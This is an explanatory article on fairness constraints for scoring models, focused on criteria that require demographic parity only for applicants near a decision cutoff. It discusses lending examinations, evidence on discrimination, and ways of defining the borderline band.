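# Fairness constraints for people near a decision threshold, and fairness required for only part of a population

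## Scores, cutoffs and group fairness criteria

Banks, universities and employers often use a statistical model to turn what they know about each applicant into a score. Applicants who reach a cutoff get the loan, the place or the interview. A fairness constraint is a condition the model must meet so that groups, such as women and men, fare alike in some measurable respect. Most fairness constraints cover everyone the model scores, but a few recent ones cover only people near the cutoff, where decisions are most open to dispute.

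### From a score to a decision

X denotes the information on one person, such as a loan applicant's income, debts and payment history. The model is a function f, and the person's score is f(X). A higher score makes acceptance more likely. The cutoff, also called the threshold or the decision boundary, is the score at which acceptance begins. Here it is 0 unless another value is given, so the bank accepts an applicant if f(X) ≥ 0 and otherwise rejects them. Setting the cutoff at 0 doesn't restrict which cutoffs a lender can use, because a lender that accepts people with scores of 620 or higher can subtract 620 from every score without changing any decision.

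Whoever uses the model must still choose a cutoff. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes this choice as a trade-off, since a lower cutoff approves more of the people who would repay but also more of those who would default. A lender that cares only about its own returns will choose the rule with the highest expected payoff. *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (Baumann and Heitz, 2022) observes that this calculation does not include fairness unless someone adds it.

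Group fairness criteria compare groups defined by a characteristic such as sex or race, called the sensitive attribute and written Z below. Deleting Z from the data does not make a model neutral, because other features can stand in for it. A postcode, for example, may reveal a lot about race. Hardt and colleagues call such features redundant encodings. For the same reason, Baumann and Heitz hold that what matters is how the decisions affect the groups, and that it is irrelevant whether the model used Z as an input.

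### An example with two groups

Suppose that 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to a bank for a loan. The figures are fictional.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear accepts (well above the cutoff) | 390 | 260 |
| Narrow accepts (just above it) | 60 | 40 |
| Narrow rejects (just below it) | 80 | 70 |
| Clear rejects (well below it) | 470 | 630 |
| All accepted | 450 (45%) | 300 (30%) |

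The difference between the two acceptance rates is the acceptance gap, here 15 percentage points. In symbols it is

|P(f(X) ≥ 0 | Z = A) − P(f(X) ≥ 0 | Z = B)|

where P(f(X) ≥ 0 | Z = A) stands for the share of group A with a score of at least 0. How near a score must lie to the cutoff to count as narrow is a matter of choice, and the table simply takes one such choice as given.

### Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds

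Demographic parity, or statistical parity, is the requirement that the bank accept the same share of each group:

P(f(X) ≥ 0 | Z = A) = P(f(X) ≥ 0 | Z = B)

Demographic parity requires an acceptance gap of zero. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) treats the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as a weaker version of this requirement. Under the rule, the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group must be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The bank in the example fails both tests because group B's acceptance rate is two thirds of group A's. If the bank still accepted 450 people from A, it would have to accept 360 from B to pass the four-fifths rule and 450 to reach parity.

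Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and others, consider demographic parity seriously flawed for two reasons. First, the percentages accepted can match even if the bank picks carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, which can happen without ill will when the bank has little past data on one group. Second, the criterion can rule out a perfect model. If people in A repay more often than people in B, a bank that correctly predicted who would repay and lent to exactly those people would still accept a higher percentage of A.

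Their alternatives bring in the outcome, Y, which is 1 for a person who would repay and 0 for one who would default. Equal opportunity is the requirement that, among the people who would repay, the bank accept the same share of each group:

P(f(X) ≥ 0 | Z = A, Y = 1) = P(f(X) ≥ 0 | Z = B, Y = 1)

Equalized odds adds the same requirement for the people who would default:

P(f(X) ≥ 0 | Z = A, Y = y) = P(f(X) ≥ 0 | Z = B, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

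A perfect model meets both, since it accepts everyone who would repay and nobody else.

The same decisions can satisfy one criterion and violate another. Suppose, for this comparison only, that 400 people in A and 250 in B would repay, and that the bank accepts 360 and 225 of them, respectively. It then accepts 90 percent of the people who would repay in each group, so equal opportunity holds, although the gap in overall acceptance rates is still 15 points. The bank also accepts 90 of the 600 people in A who would default (15 percent) and 75 of the 750 in B (10 percent), so equalized odds fails.

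According to Baumann and Heitz, which criterion fits depends on what the people concerned deserve. Demographic parity fits when everyone has an equal claim to the favourable decision. If the claim depends on whether a person would repay, the right comparison is between people with the same Y, which leads to equalized odds or equal opportunity. Equal opportunity is already a requirement for only part of the population, the people who would repay. Anyone with the scores and group labels can check demographic parity on the day of the decision, but checking the other two criteria requires outcomes, and a bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Most of the work on fairness near the cutoff starts from demographic parity.

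### Parity at one cutoff and parity of whole distributions

The formula for demographic parity above holds the cutoff fixed. If the bank in the example accepts only the clear accepts, the rates fall to 39 and 26 percent and the gap is 13 points. If it also accepts the narrow rejects, the rates are 53 and 37 percent and the gap is 16 points. Moving the cutoff can change the gap much more than this. Suppose another bank accepts 300 people from each group, and all 300 from A score far above the cutoff while all 300 from B only just reach it. Its acceptance gap is zero, but if it raises the cutoff slightly, it will accept the same 300 people from A and none from B.

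Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, proposed a requirement that rules this out. Under strong demographic parity, as they named it, the scores themselves have the same distribution in every group, so that the acceptance rates agree wherever the cutoff lies. He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Fairness Where It Matters*, set the strong form beside the weak one, which is parity at a single predetermined cutoff. Their measure for the strong form is the largest gap that any cutoff θ would produce:

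max over θ of |P(f(X) > θ | Z = A) − P(f(X) > θ | Z = B)|

Strong parity holds when this maximum is zero, which means that weak parity holds at every cutoff. Weak parity at one cutoff does not guarantee it at any other.

Jiang and colleagues use the average gap over all cutoffs instead of the largest gap. For scores between 0 and 1, they prove that this average equals the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two groups' score distributions, which is the smallest average shift in scores that would turn one distribution into the other. If the average gap is 0.1, one group's scores would have to move by at least 0.1 on average to match the other's. The average gap is zero only if the distributions are already the same.

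Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* that requiring equal score distributions across groups also constrains the model at scores that may have nothing to do with the fairness concern, and that doing so can reduce accuracy considerably. A constraint on borderline applicants falls between a constraint at one cutoff and a constraint at every cutoff. It governs how the groups compare over a range of scores or ranks around the cutoff, called the band from here on.

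Under strong parity, the groups have identical score distributions, so the same share of each group falls within any band of scores. Parity at the cutoff alone does not guarantee this. In the example of the bank that accepts 300 people from each group, 30 percent of group B scores just above the cutoff, while nobody from group A does.

### Where the idea came from

The narrower criterion began as a by-product of *SLIDE* (Kim, Ohn and colleagues, 2022), which addresses a technical difficulty in training fair models. A training algorithm improves a model through many small adjustments, but acceptance is all or nothing, so a small adjustment usually changes no acceptances. The usual remedy is to replace the yes-or-no count with a surrogate, a function that changes gradually. The paper's main contribution is a new surrogate, also called SLIDE.

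Kim and colleagues examined the gradient of the resulting constraint, which is the direction in which it pushes the model at each step. They found that the push came only from people whose scores lay between the cutoff and a short distance τ above it. They then defined a criterion for those people alone, which compares the share of each group that falls in this strip. They named it DI-boundary, after "disparate impact" (DI), their term for the acceptance gap. It leaves out people with very high scores, whom they call "super-performers". The criterion appears in the closing discussion, after the main experiments, which test the surrogate on fairness for the whole population. In that discussion, they say that most existing constraints demand fairness for all individuals, and they suggest studying "partial fairness", in which a model is fair only for a specific subset of the population.

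Three years later, He and colleagues used the same name, apparently independently, as they do not cite the SLIDE paper. They start from the applicants' point of view. In school admissions, they argue, accepting the strongest candidates and rejecting the weakest causes little controversy, but near the threshold a small disparity in scores can reverse the outcome, and people complain. Their constraint covers a chosen range of ranks within each group.

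Two papers from spring 2026 develop the idea further. Both build on the 2025 paper, and neither cites Kim and colleagues. Charpentier and colleagues require parity at a few chosen cutoffs or quantiles, or across an interval of scores. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, require parity only above a threshold, and one of their examples is hospital patients at high predicted risk.

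*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) uses "partial fairness" in a second sense, to mean a degree of fairness between ignoring a criterion and meeting it in full. A bank that cut its acceptance gap from 15 points to 5 would be partially fair in that sense, though the requirement would still apply to every applicant. Kim and He and their colleagues use "partial" to refer to the people covered. A constraint can be partial in both senses if it tolerates some disparity within the band and ignores any disparity outside it.

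In the example, clear accepts account for 13 of the 15 percentage points in the acceptance gap, and narrow accepts account for the other 2. The bank could narrowly accept 60 applicants from each group and still accept 45 percent of A and 32 percent of B overall. This raises the question of what a fairness criterion for borderline cases would achieve for applicants from group B. A second question is whether fairness for only some people is ever enough, and what would justify requiring it for them but not for everyone.

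## Reasons for and against singling out borderline cases

A constraint that covers only people near the cutoff permits disparities elsewhere that a broader constraint would forbid, so it needs a justification. Its supporters argue that small differences in score matter only near the cutoff, that people dispute decisions there the most, and that parity over the whole range makes a model less accurate. US bank examiners look for discrimination among borderline applicants in particular because lenders have the most discretion over them.

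### Small differences in score

Suppose a bank lends to people with scores of 620 or higher, and a flaw in its model takes 5 points off every applicant from group B. Someone who deserved 750 still gets a loan, and someone who deserved 500 would not have got one anyway. The flaw changes the outcome only for group B applicants who deserved between 620 and 624.

Changing decisions near the cutoff also costs the bank little. Suppose it earns $1,000 on a loan that the customer repays and loses $9,000 on one that ends in default. It breaks even on applicants with a 90 percent chance of repaying, so a bank that cares only about profit puts its cutoff there. It loses an average of $100 on an applicant with an 89 percent chance (0.89 × $1,000 − 0.11 × $9,000) and $2,000 on one with a 70 percent chance. If the bank has to accept more people from group B, those just below the cutoff are the cheapest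 to add.

Both arguments assume that the scores are nearly right. Suppose the band runs from 610 to 630, and an applicant should have scored 640. If a flaw in the model takes 25 points off her score, she gets 615, so the bank rejects her but the constraint covers her. If it takes off 50, she gets 590, which is outside the band. Larger errors push people further below the cutoff, so a narrow band can leave out the people the model has harmed most.

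Errors of that size can begin long before anyone applies. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a National Consumer Law Center press release, cites a finding that Black women were 256 percent more likely than white men to receive subprime loans, which usually carry higher interest rates. A borrower who falls behind on an expensive loan has a worse credit history the next time she applies, and her score may then be far below the cutoff.

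How much this objection matters depends on how the constraint defines the band. The boundary gap of Kim and colleagues covers a strip of scores, so an applicant at 590 does not count toward it. The constraint of He and colleagues instead ranks people within their own group and requires the groups to have equal score distributions over a chosen range of ranks. Suppose the range runs from the top 25 percent to the top 50 percent, and the bank in the earlier example accepts the top 45 percent of group A and the top 30 percent of group B. Under the constraint, people at the same rank within this range must have the same score in both groups. The cutoff must then fall at the same rank in both groups, which makes the acceptance rates equal.

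If the bank still accepted 450 people from A, it would have to accept 150 more from B, namely the 70 narrow rejects and the 80 highest-scoring clear rejects. Unlike a constraint on a strip of scores, a constraint on ranks can therefore help people who score well below the cutoff, as long as their rank lies inside the range.

### Contested decisions

He et al. expect fairness near a school admission threshold to bring benefits such as fewer complaints and more equal educational opportunities. They extend their argument about disputed admissions to mortgages. When a bank uses a model to predict applicants' risk, they say, concerns about fairness arise mainly for those with medium risk scores, who are "on the cusp of approval."

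One of those two benefits can occur without the other. People complain only if they suspect that the decision could have gone the other way. An applicant who misses by two points has an obvious reason to question the decision, while one who misses by a hundred may assume that the bank was right, even if an error in her file explains the whole difference. Other people never apply because a lender has discouraged them. Rouzer gives the example of lenders that choose not to open branches or advertise in Black communities. People who never apply have no score, so no constraint on scores can protect them, and most of them won't appear in a count of complaints.

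An institution that wants fewer disputes has a reason to concentrate on borderline cases, but that reason is reputation or administrative convenience. He et al. do not offer evidence that the decisions people dispute most are the most unfair. The version of their paper published in 2026, *Enforcing Fair Predicted Scores on Intervals of Percentiles by Difference-of-Convex Constraints*, no longer has "where it matters" in its title, though the claim is still in the abstract.

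The argument is stronger if it doesn't rely on complaints. Near the cutoff, the bank has little evidence for preferring the person it accepts to the person it rejects. It may be unable to tell from its model whether applicants who score 622 repay more often than applicants who score 618. If so, it has a weak answer when the applicant at 618 asks why she was judged worse, and it gives up little by treating the two alike. But this reasoning also applies to two applicants from the same group, so it supports a second look at everyone near the cutoff as much as it supports parity between groups.

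### Discretion in close cases

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, gives its examiners a different reason to look at borderline applicants. The examiners are checking for disparate treatment, which means treating an applicant differently because of race, sex or another legally protected characteristic. According to *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2025), a chapter of the FDIC's examination manual, this may be more likely among applicants who are neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified. Lenders have more room for judgement in close cases, and the outcome may also depend on how much they help the applicant, for instance by suggesting how to resolve a credit problem or pointing out a strength that makes up for a weakness.

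The chapter illustrates this with two couples who apply to the same lender for similar car loans. The lender finds adverse information in a white couple's credit report, discusses it with them, learns that it concerns a court judgment that has since been vacated, and approves the loan. When the lender finds adverse information in a minority couple's report, it rejects them without giving them a chance to discuss it. The lender had no duty to help anyone, but once it helped the white couple, it had to offer the same help to others.

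A scoring model has no such discretion, because it applies the same formula to the applicant at 619 and the applicant at 750. If a bank follows the scores mechanically, the FDIC's argument gives no reason to expect more bias near the cutoff than elsewhere. The argument does apply to what staff do before and after the model scores an applicant. They may help one applicant correct her credit report and leave another's errors in place. They may also override the model by approving someone below the cutoff (a low-side override) or rejecting someone above it (a high-side override).

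The FDIC's *Fair Lending*, an appendix to the manual, describes how examiners check overrides. Suppose a bank with a cutoff score of 620 has approved some white applicants below it, the lowest at 600. The examiner checks whether the reasons for those approvals also apply to any minority applicant the bank rejected with a score of 600 or more. If they do, the bank has to explain the difference in treatment.

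The argument from discretion supports checking how staff treat borderline applicants. Making the two groups' scores match near 620 would not have corrected the minority couple's credit report or prompted anyone to phone them. The argument supports a constraint on the model's scores only if the model has learned from past decisions in which staff used their discretion unfairly.

### Evidence on where discrimination occurs

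The theory of aversive racism, which the psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio developed, predicts more discrimination in borderline cases. According to the theory, many white people sincerely believe in equality but also have negative feelings about Black people that they do not acknowledge. They avoid discriminating when it would be obvious, as it would be if they rejected an excellent Black candidate. When a Black candidate has a mixed record, they can reject the candidate and tell themselves that the weak part of the record was the reason.

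In a test of this prediction, two samples of white participants, one from 1988–1989 and the other from 1998–1999, made selection decisions about Black and white candidates for a job. In both samples, participants treated Black and white candidates alike when their qualifications were clearly strong or clearly weak, but discriminated against Black candidates when the right decision was less clear. Participants in the later sample reported less racial prejudice but still discriminated in ambiguous cases.

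This is the most direct evidence for focusing on borderline cases, but it concerns decisions, and bias in decisions can look concentrated even when the underlying bias is not. If every participant had taken the same few points off every Black candidate, they would still have chosen the strongest candidates and rejected the weakest. The gap would have appeared only in between, just as a 5-point flaw matters only near a bank's cutoff. The experiment is therefore consistent with both the theory that people discriminate only when they have an excuse and a small, uniform penalty.

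A study that measures ratings can help distinguish a general penalty from one that appears only in ambiguous cases. In *Two Alternative Hypotheses Explaining the Over-Representation of Black Men and Women*, a master's thesis on diversity management jobs, Grelle (2006) found that white participants rated the Black applicant lower for every job, after accounting for qualifications, job type, and the tendency to match particular jobs with particular races. This finding fits a general penalty better, but it is an average and does not establish that strong and weak applicants lost the same amount.

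If a bank uses a score only once, to accept or reject applicants, a small penalty to the score makes no difference to people far from the cutoff. But if the bank later uses the same score to set a credit limit or an interest rate, the penalty also hurts strong applicants.

The best-known field experiment on hiring suggests that strong candidates also face discrimination. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, randomly giving each a name more common among white or among Black Americans. Résumés with white-sounding names received about 50 percent more calls from employers. Improving a résumé raised the chance of a call much more for white-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones, so the gap was wider among stronger résumés.

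That result is evidence against the assumption that quality protects people from discrimination, but it is less clear what it implies about distance from a cutoff. Employers responded to fewer than one résumé in ten, so even a good résumé may have been a close case, and a weaker one may have had little chance under either name. To judge how close an applicant was to the cutoff, a researcher has to know both how selective the decision was and how good the applicant was.

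Mortgage records provide evidence from real decisions. For *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study, Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992) added details of applicants' finances and properties to the lending data that banks already had to report. In the reported data, lenders denied minority applicants 2.7 times as often as white applicants. Minority applicants had, on average, larger debts, weaker credit histories and larger loans relative to the value of the property. After the researchers adjusted for these and other differences, the ratio fell to roughly 1.6.

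Critics objected that the study left out relevant variables, used the wrong statistical model and contained data errors. If lenders see something that differs between the groups and that the researchers did not measure, it may explain part of the remaining gap, rather than race. Browne reviewed these objections in *Mortgage Lending in Boston? A Response to the Critics* and reported that race still affected the chance of getting a mortgage in 1990, even after the analysis incorporated the concerns of some of the strongest critics.

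Others, including the economist Gary Becker, thought the study should have looked at defaults. Tootell, another co-author of the study, describes them as believing that a quick comparison of default rates would explain why minority applicants fared worse. Average default rates can't settle this, because they mix borrowers who barely qualified with borrowers who clearly did. Tests that compare outcomes at the margin try to avoid this problem, but they have their own difficulties.

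The Boston ratio of 1.6 to 1 is also an average, so it could come from lenders who treated all minority applicants somewhat worse, or from lenders who treated most applicants equally and borderline minority applicants much worse. The ratio is evidence that lenders discriminated, but it doesn't by itself support a constraint near the cutoff.

Some lending discrimination affects applicants who were approved. According to BankersOnline's *Update On Fair Lending Exams*, an undated trade report, the FDIC had referred 35 cases to the US Department of Justice, none of which came from an analysis of denials. Most concerned discriminatory interest rates and other terms, which examiners found by comparing approved applicants with one another. These numbers partly reflect a shift in examiners' emphasis away from denials, which the report also describes. Still, a bank with equal acceptance rates near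 its cutoff could charge approved applicants from one group more.

### How examiners review marginal applicants

Examiners call a decision marginal if the applicant was neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified, and they compare marginal denials from a protected group with marginal approvals from a comparison group. The FDIC appendix lists signs of marginal denials and approvals. A denial is marginal if the applicant nearly met the requirement the bank cited, or if the bank failed to take reasonable steps to get information it needed. It is also marginal if it depended on a judgement that another person might have made differently, such as whether a few late payments form a "pattern." An approval is marginal if the applicant barely met the standard, or if the bank waived a requirement or helped the applicant meet one.

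Some marginal denials do not look like close calls at first. The appendix describes an applicant whose debt payments take up 50 percent of income, when the guideline is 36 percent. The application may still list assets that could pay off enough of the debt, or part-time earnings that the bank did not count. A score might place this applicant far outside the band around the threshold, but an examiner who reads the file can see that the decision might easily have gone the other way.

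The FDIC samples files because reading them takes time. When it compares acceptances and rejections, a lender falls in the largest category if it has rejected more than 150 people from a protected group and accepted more than 250 from the comparison group. The bank in the earlier example is in this category, with 700 rejections in group B and 450 acceptances in group A. Examiners would review 75 to 150 of the rejections and 100 to 300 of the acceptances, but no more than five times as many acceptances as rejections.

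Focusing on marginal files is partly a way to make good use of limited reading time. When a bank has checked its own lending, the FDIC asks whether it chose files "to focus on marginal applicants or, in the alternative, selected randomly," so it also accepts a random sample. When there are many files, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, compares them mainly by statistical modelling. *Comparative File Review vs Matched-Pair Testing* (2026), a guide from Rata Associates, which sells fair-lending software, describes this modelling as an analysis of the whole population. It also quotes the OCC's warning to examiners not to dismiss a statistical result merely because a manual file review found nothing.

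These reviews have continued despite a large change in US policy. Until recently, regulators also looked for disparate impact, which occurs when a policy that treats everyone the same excludes one group more than another without sufficient business justification. In July 2025, the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, as its *Fair Lending* (2025) announced. The FDIC removed the subject from its manual the following month. Both agencies kept the statement that disparate treatment may be more likely in the middle group. The statement also appears in the OCC's *Fair Lending* (2023), the amended handbook, which incorporates procedures that the federal banking agencies adopted jointly in 2009. Rata Associates found in 2026 that no newer edition had replaced those procedures.

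The rules for lenders also changed when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The new version, which took effect on July 21, 2026, expressly eliminates disparate impact, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of community development groups in Massachusetts sued to overturn the changes, Rouzer reports. By then, California's legislature had passed a bill to strengthen the state's own enforcement, according to Place's *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (2026).

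A lender can't defend a parity constraint simply by pointing out that federal examiners also concentrate on marginal applicants. Examiners compare how a lender treated similar people, whereas demographic parity, including its partial versions, compares results across groups. According to the FDIC appendix, a bank may give rejected applicants from a protected group a second review if the review only checks that the bank applied its standards evenly. If the bank applies different standards to that group, examiners treat this as overt evidence of discrimination.

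### The cost of parity over the whole range

Like Charpentier and colleagues, He and colleagues object that strong demographic parity can make predictions worse. Requiring parity only within a range of ranks leaves more models to choose from. If two groups have identical score distributions, their distributions also match within any range of ranks, so every model that satisfies the full requirement also satisfies the partial one, and some models satisfy only the partial one. The best available fit to the training data therefore cannot be worse under the partial requirement. Only experiments can establish how much accuracy a narrower constraint preserves in practice.

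The gain in accuracy is relative to parity at every cutoff, but many institutions would otherwise use ordinary demographic parity, which applies at one cutoff. If the range of ranks contains the cutoff in both groups, strong partial parity requires equal acceptance rates, as ordinary parity does, and also equal scores at the surrounding ranks. It is therefore stricter than ordinary parity and can't be more accurate on the training data. Closing the boundary gap doesn't guarantee ordinary parity, because a bank can equalise the numbers just above the cutoff while its overall acceptance rates remain far apart.

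A bank that finds full parity too expensive can also tolerate some disparity. The constraints proposed by He and colleagues allow this through a number κ between 0 and 1, which sets the largest violation the user will accept. Strong parity with a loose κ would limit extreme disparities at every score, whereas a strict constraint on a narrow band of scores would not limit disparities outside it. The better choice depends on where disparities do harm, which can't be determined from accuracy alone.

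Accuracy is measured against the outcomes in the data. If a university trains its model to predict whom admissions officers accepted in the past, and those officers marked down applicants from group B, a more accurate model will reproduce their decisions more closely. Some of the accuracy the university keeps by leaving the top and bottom of the range unconstrained would then come from repeating the officers' bias.

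### When a borderline constraint is a reasonable choice

A narrow constraint is easiest to defend when the score is used only for one yes-or-no decision. A university that only admits or rejects treats everyone well above the cutoff alike. If it also gives scholarships to its highest scorers, there is a second cutoff near the top of the range, and a constraint around the admission cutoff doesn't protect people who just miss a scholarship.

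The university or bank also needs some assurance that the scores far from the cutoff are sound. In the earlier example, most of the acceptance gap comes from clear accepts. If group A has more applicants with strong and correct records, the bank may have good reason to leave that part of the gap and work on the rest. But if that part comes from errors in credit reports, or from a feature that stands in for race, a constraint that equalises the narrow accepts doesn't fix the larger problem. The bank can't tell which is true from the scores alone, so it has to examine the records behind them, including those of people it would clearly reject.

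If the scores are sound, constraining a band of ranks has an advantage over requiring parity at a single cutoff when the cutoff moves. A university may admit the top 30 percent of applicants one year and the top 35 percent the next, depending on how many places it has. A constraint on all the ranks between the two cutoffs, with a margin on either side, secures parity at both and leaves the university free to rank its strongest and weakest applicants as accurately as it can.

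If the worry is instead that loan officers help some borderline applicants more than others, the bank should compare how its officers handled those applications. A constraint on the model's scores would not stop officers from helping applicants unequally.

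## Choosing who counts as borderline

A bank that wants to apply a fairness constraint to applicants near the cutoff has to define "near", and each definition picks out different people. The bank can measure distance from the cutoff in score points, predicted probability or rank, or it can count applicants as near when their scores are too imprecise to show which side of the cutoff they belong on.

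To compare them, suppose the scores in the earlier example follow a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 50 points and an average of 614 in group A and 594 in group B. A cutoff of 620 then accepts 45 percent of A and 30 percent of B, as before.

### Distance in score

The simplest band contains everyone within a fixed number of points of the cutoff, such as 610 to 630 for a cutoff of 620. Applicants can understand it, and its limits are the same for both groups. It also fits the argument about small flaws, because an error of up to 10 points can change the outcome only for people within 10 points of the cutoff.

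In many models, one point of score has no fixed meaning. A linear model computes a weighted sum of a person's features, written θᵀx, and accepts the person if the sum is at least 0. *Fairness Constraints* (2015) uses this sum as the person's signed distance from the decision boundary. If the bank multiplies every weight by 10, every score becomes ten times as large, but no score changes sign, so no decision changes. However, a band from 0 to 0.2 now contains only the people who used to score between 0 and 0.02.

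This can make a constraint meaningless. In the example, the narrow accepts are 6 percent of A and 4 percent of B, a boundary gap of 2 percentage points. If their scores are evenly spaced, multiplying all scores by 10 leaves 0.6 and 0.4 percent in the band. The gap falls to 0.2 points, but the same people get loans. Training can do this unintentionally, since larger weights are one way to shrink the gap.

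The bank therefore has to fix the unit first, such as by dividing every score by the standard deviation of all scores. But extreme scores can inflate the standard deviation, which widens the band even though those scores are far from the threshold. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) examined Adult, a set of census records for predicting income, and COMPAS, a set of criminal records for predicting reoffending. Most people were near the boundary, but more than 5 percent were very far from it, almost all on the positive side. The distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles is a safer unit.

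### Predicted probability

Many models convert the score to a probability. Logistic regression uses the formula 1/(1 + e^(−f(X))), so a score of 0 becomes 50 percent. The conversion alone doesn't solve the problem of scale. A score of 0.4 becomes 60 percent, but if the score is first multiplied by 10, it becomes 98 percent. Calibration gives the unit a meaning. In a calibrated model, for example, about 90 percent of the people with a predicted 90 percent chance of repaying do repay.

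With calibrated probabilities, the bank can state the width of the band in money. The bank in the earlier loan example breaks even at a 90 percent chance of repayment, and each percentage point above or below that changes its expected profit by $100. A band from 88 to 92 percent therefore covers the applicants on whom it expects to gain or lose at most $200. The band belongs around the cutoff rather than around 50 percent, because an applicant with a 50 percent chance is the hardest to predict but is a clear reject for this bank.

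The bank needs outcomes to check calibration, but it has them only for people it accepted. It has to extrapolate below the cutoff, so it knows least about the half of the band that contains the people it narrowly rejected.

### Rank within a group and rank in the whole pool

He and colleagues avoid units by using ranks. A person's rank is the share of their own group with a higher score:

rank of score θ in group A = P(f(X) > θ | Z = A)

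The band is an interval of ranks, such as 25 to 50 percent. Multiplying the scores by 10 leaves every rank unchanged, as does any other transformation that keeps people in the same order. Charpentier and colleagues list this as an advantage of constraints on quantiles, the scores found at given ranks. The band also contains the same share of each group by construction, so comparing those shares is uninformative.

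The drawback of using ranks within each group is that people with very different scores can count as borderline. In the example, ranks of 25 to 50 percent correspond to scores of 614 to 648 in group A and 594 to 628 in group B. An applicant from B with a score of 596 is in the band although she missed the cutoff by 24 points, while an applicant from A who missed it by 8 points is not. At the upper end, the band includes an applicant from A with 645 and leaves out one from B with 630. A bank that suspects its model underrates group B has a reason to accept this. If the bank trusts the scores, it is treating some applicants as close to the cutoff when they are not.

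Ranking everyone together avoids the mismatch. Pooled ranks of 30 to 45 percent correspond to scores of about 610 to 631 in every group. This suits a university with a fixed number of places, because its cutoff is a rank. It suits a lender with a fixed cutoff of 620 less well, because a stronger set of applicants next year could raise the band's scores above 620.

A large group also dominates the pool. With 10,000 people in A and 500 in B, pooled ranks are almost the same as ranks within A. In experiments on artificial data, Charpentier and colleagues compare thresholds at the quartiles of the pooled scores with thresholds at the quartiles of one group's scores. Using one group's quartiles forces the other group to match them, and the researchers expect this to increase prediction error when the targets are far from the other group's original scores.

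A constraint can also fix score and rank together. In the constraint by Le Nhat and colleagues, the user chooses a threshold and a proportion p, and every group must have exactly the share p at or below the threshold and the same distribution of scores above it. Charpentier and colleagues give one version of their constraint that does something similar at both ends of a band. Because such definitions describe the scores that the corrected model should produce, they don't identify the borderline applicants under the bank's present model, in which the same score usually has a different rank in each group.

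### Picking an interval of ranks

For users with no particular interval in mind, He and colleagues recommend a procedure:

1. Find the acceptance rate p, from past decisions or an estimate. If there is no record, choose a cutoff, train a model without any fairness constraint, and take the share of people it places above the cutoff.
2. List several intervals of ranks that contain p.
3. Among these, choose the interval over which the unconstrained model is most unfair.

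The bank in the example accepts 750 of its 2,000 applicants, so p is 37.5 percent. Suppose it considers the interval from 35 to 40 percent. Neither group's present acceptance rate is in this interval, because the people in it score 627 to 633 in group A, where they all get loans, and 607 to 613 in group B, where none of them do. The interval still works as a constraint, because if the bank keeps accepting 37.5 percent of applicants overall, equal scores at these ranks bring both groups' acceptance rates to 37.5 percent.

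The third step needs more care because the measure of unfairness depends on the interval's width. This measure is the largest difference in acceptance rates between the groups that any cutoff would produce among people in the interval. For 35 to 40 percent, it is 100 percentage points, because a cutoff of 620 separates the groups completely. For 25 to 50 percent, it is about 62 percentage points, even though the model is the same and its scores differ by 20 points between the groups at every rank. Narrow intervals leave less room for the groups' scores to overlap, so a user who compares intervals of different widths will tend to choose the narrowest. Comparing only intervals of equal width removes this effect. It also helps to choose the interval on one part of the data and measure unfairness on another, since the largest of several noisy estimates is usually too large.

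The procedure also doesn't guarantee that the people it selects are borderline. He and colleagues applied it to three datasets. For predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, the interval was 5 to 30 percent. For predicting whether a bank's client would open a term deposit, it was 0 to 25 percent, which includes the client with the highest score. For predicting whether law students would pass the bar exam on the first attempt, it was 70 to 100 percent, which includes the student with the lowest score. He and colleagues themselves argue that results for people at these extremes seldom cause controversy. A user who wants only close cases has to limit how far the interval extends on each side of p.

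*Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (2020) had already suggested consulting an unconstrained model, though for a different purpose. The paper constrains error rates at selected points. A bank can decide where the relevant range ends by looking at how a score learned without fairness constraints performs. The choice depends on how many bad loans the bank will tolerate or how much it wants to earn.

### Scores that measurement error cannot separate

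Employers who test job applicants have a statistical way to decide when two scores are too close to rank. It starts from the error of measurement, the difference between the score a person obtained and their true score. Harvill (1991), in *Standard Error of Measurement*, describes the standard error of measurement as the spread of these errors for a test. Reliability is a number from 0 to 1 that is higher when scores contain less random error. For the difference between two people, the formula is

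standard error of the difference = SD × √(1 − reliability) × √2

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores. The factor √2 is there because both scores contain error. With an SD of 10 and a reliability of 0.90, the result is 10 × 0.316 × 1.414 = 4.47 points. Multiplying by 1.96, the usual factor for 95 percent confidence, gives a band of about 8.8 points. The test can't reliably rank two people whose scores are closer than that.

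A fixed cutoff has no measurement error, so the bank should leave out the factor of √2 when comparing one person with the cutoff. That gives 1.96 × 3.16, or about 6.2 points on either side.

The width of the band depends on the reliability estimate. Scherbaum, Dickson and colleagues (2018), in *Creating Test Score Bands for Assessments Involving Ratings*, report that reliability is typically above 0.70 for written tests but 0.61 or less for structured interviews, when estimated from the agreement between independent interviewers. At 0.61, the 95 percent band in the example grows from 8.8 to 17.3 points. According to *Potential Effects of Banding as a Function of Test Reliability*, bands based on moderate or low reliability are likely to be wider than the standard deviation and to include a large part of the applicant pool. Scherbaum and colleagues therefore recommend a width of one standard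 error of the difference for ratings, without the factor of 1.96. Bowler, Gasperson and colleagues (2013) dispute the formula itself, arguing that the usual standard error of measurement is the wrong quantity to put into it.

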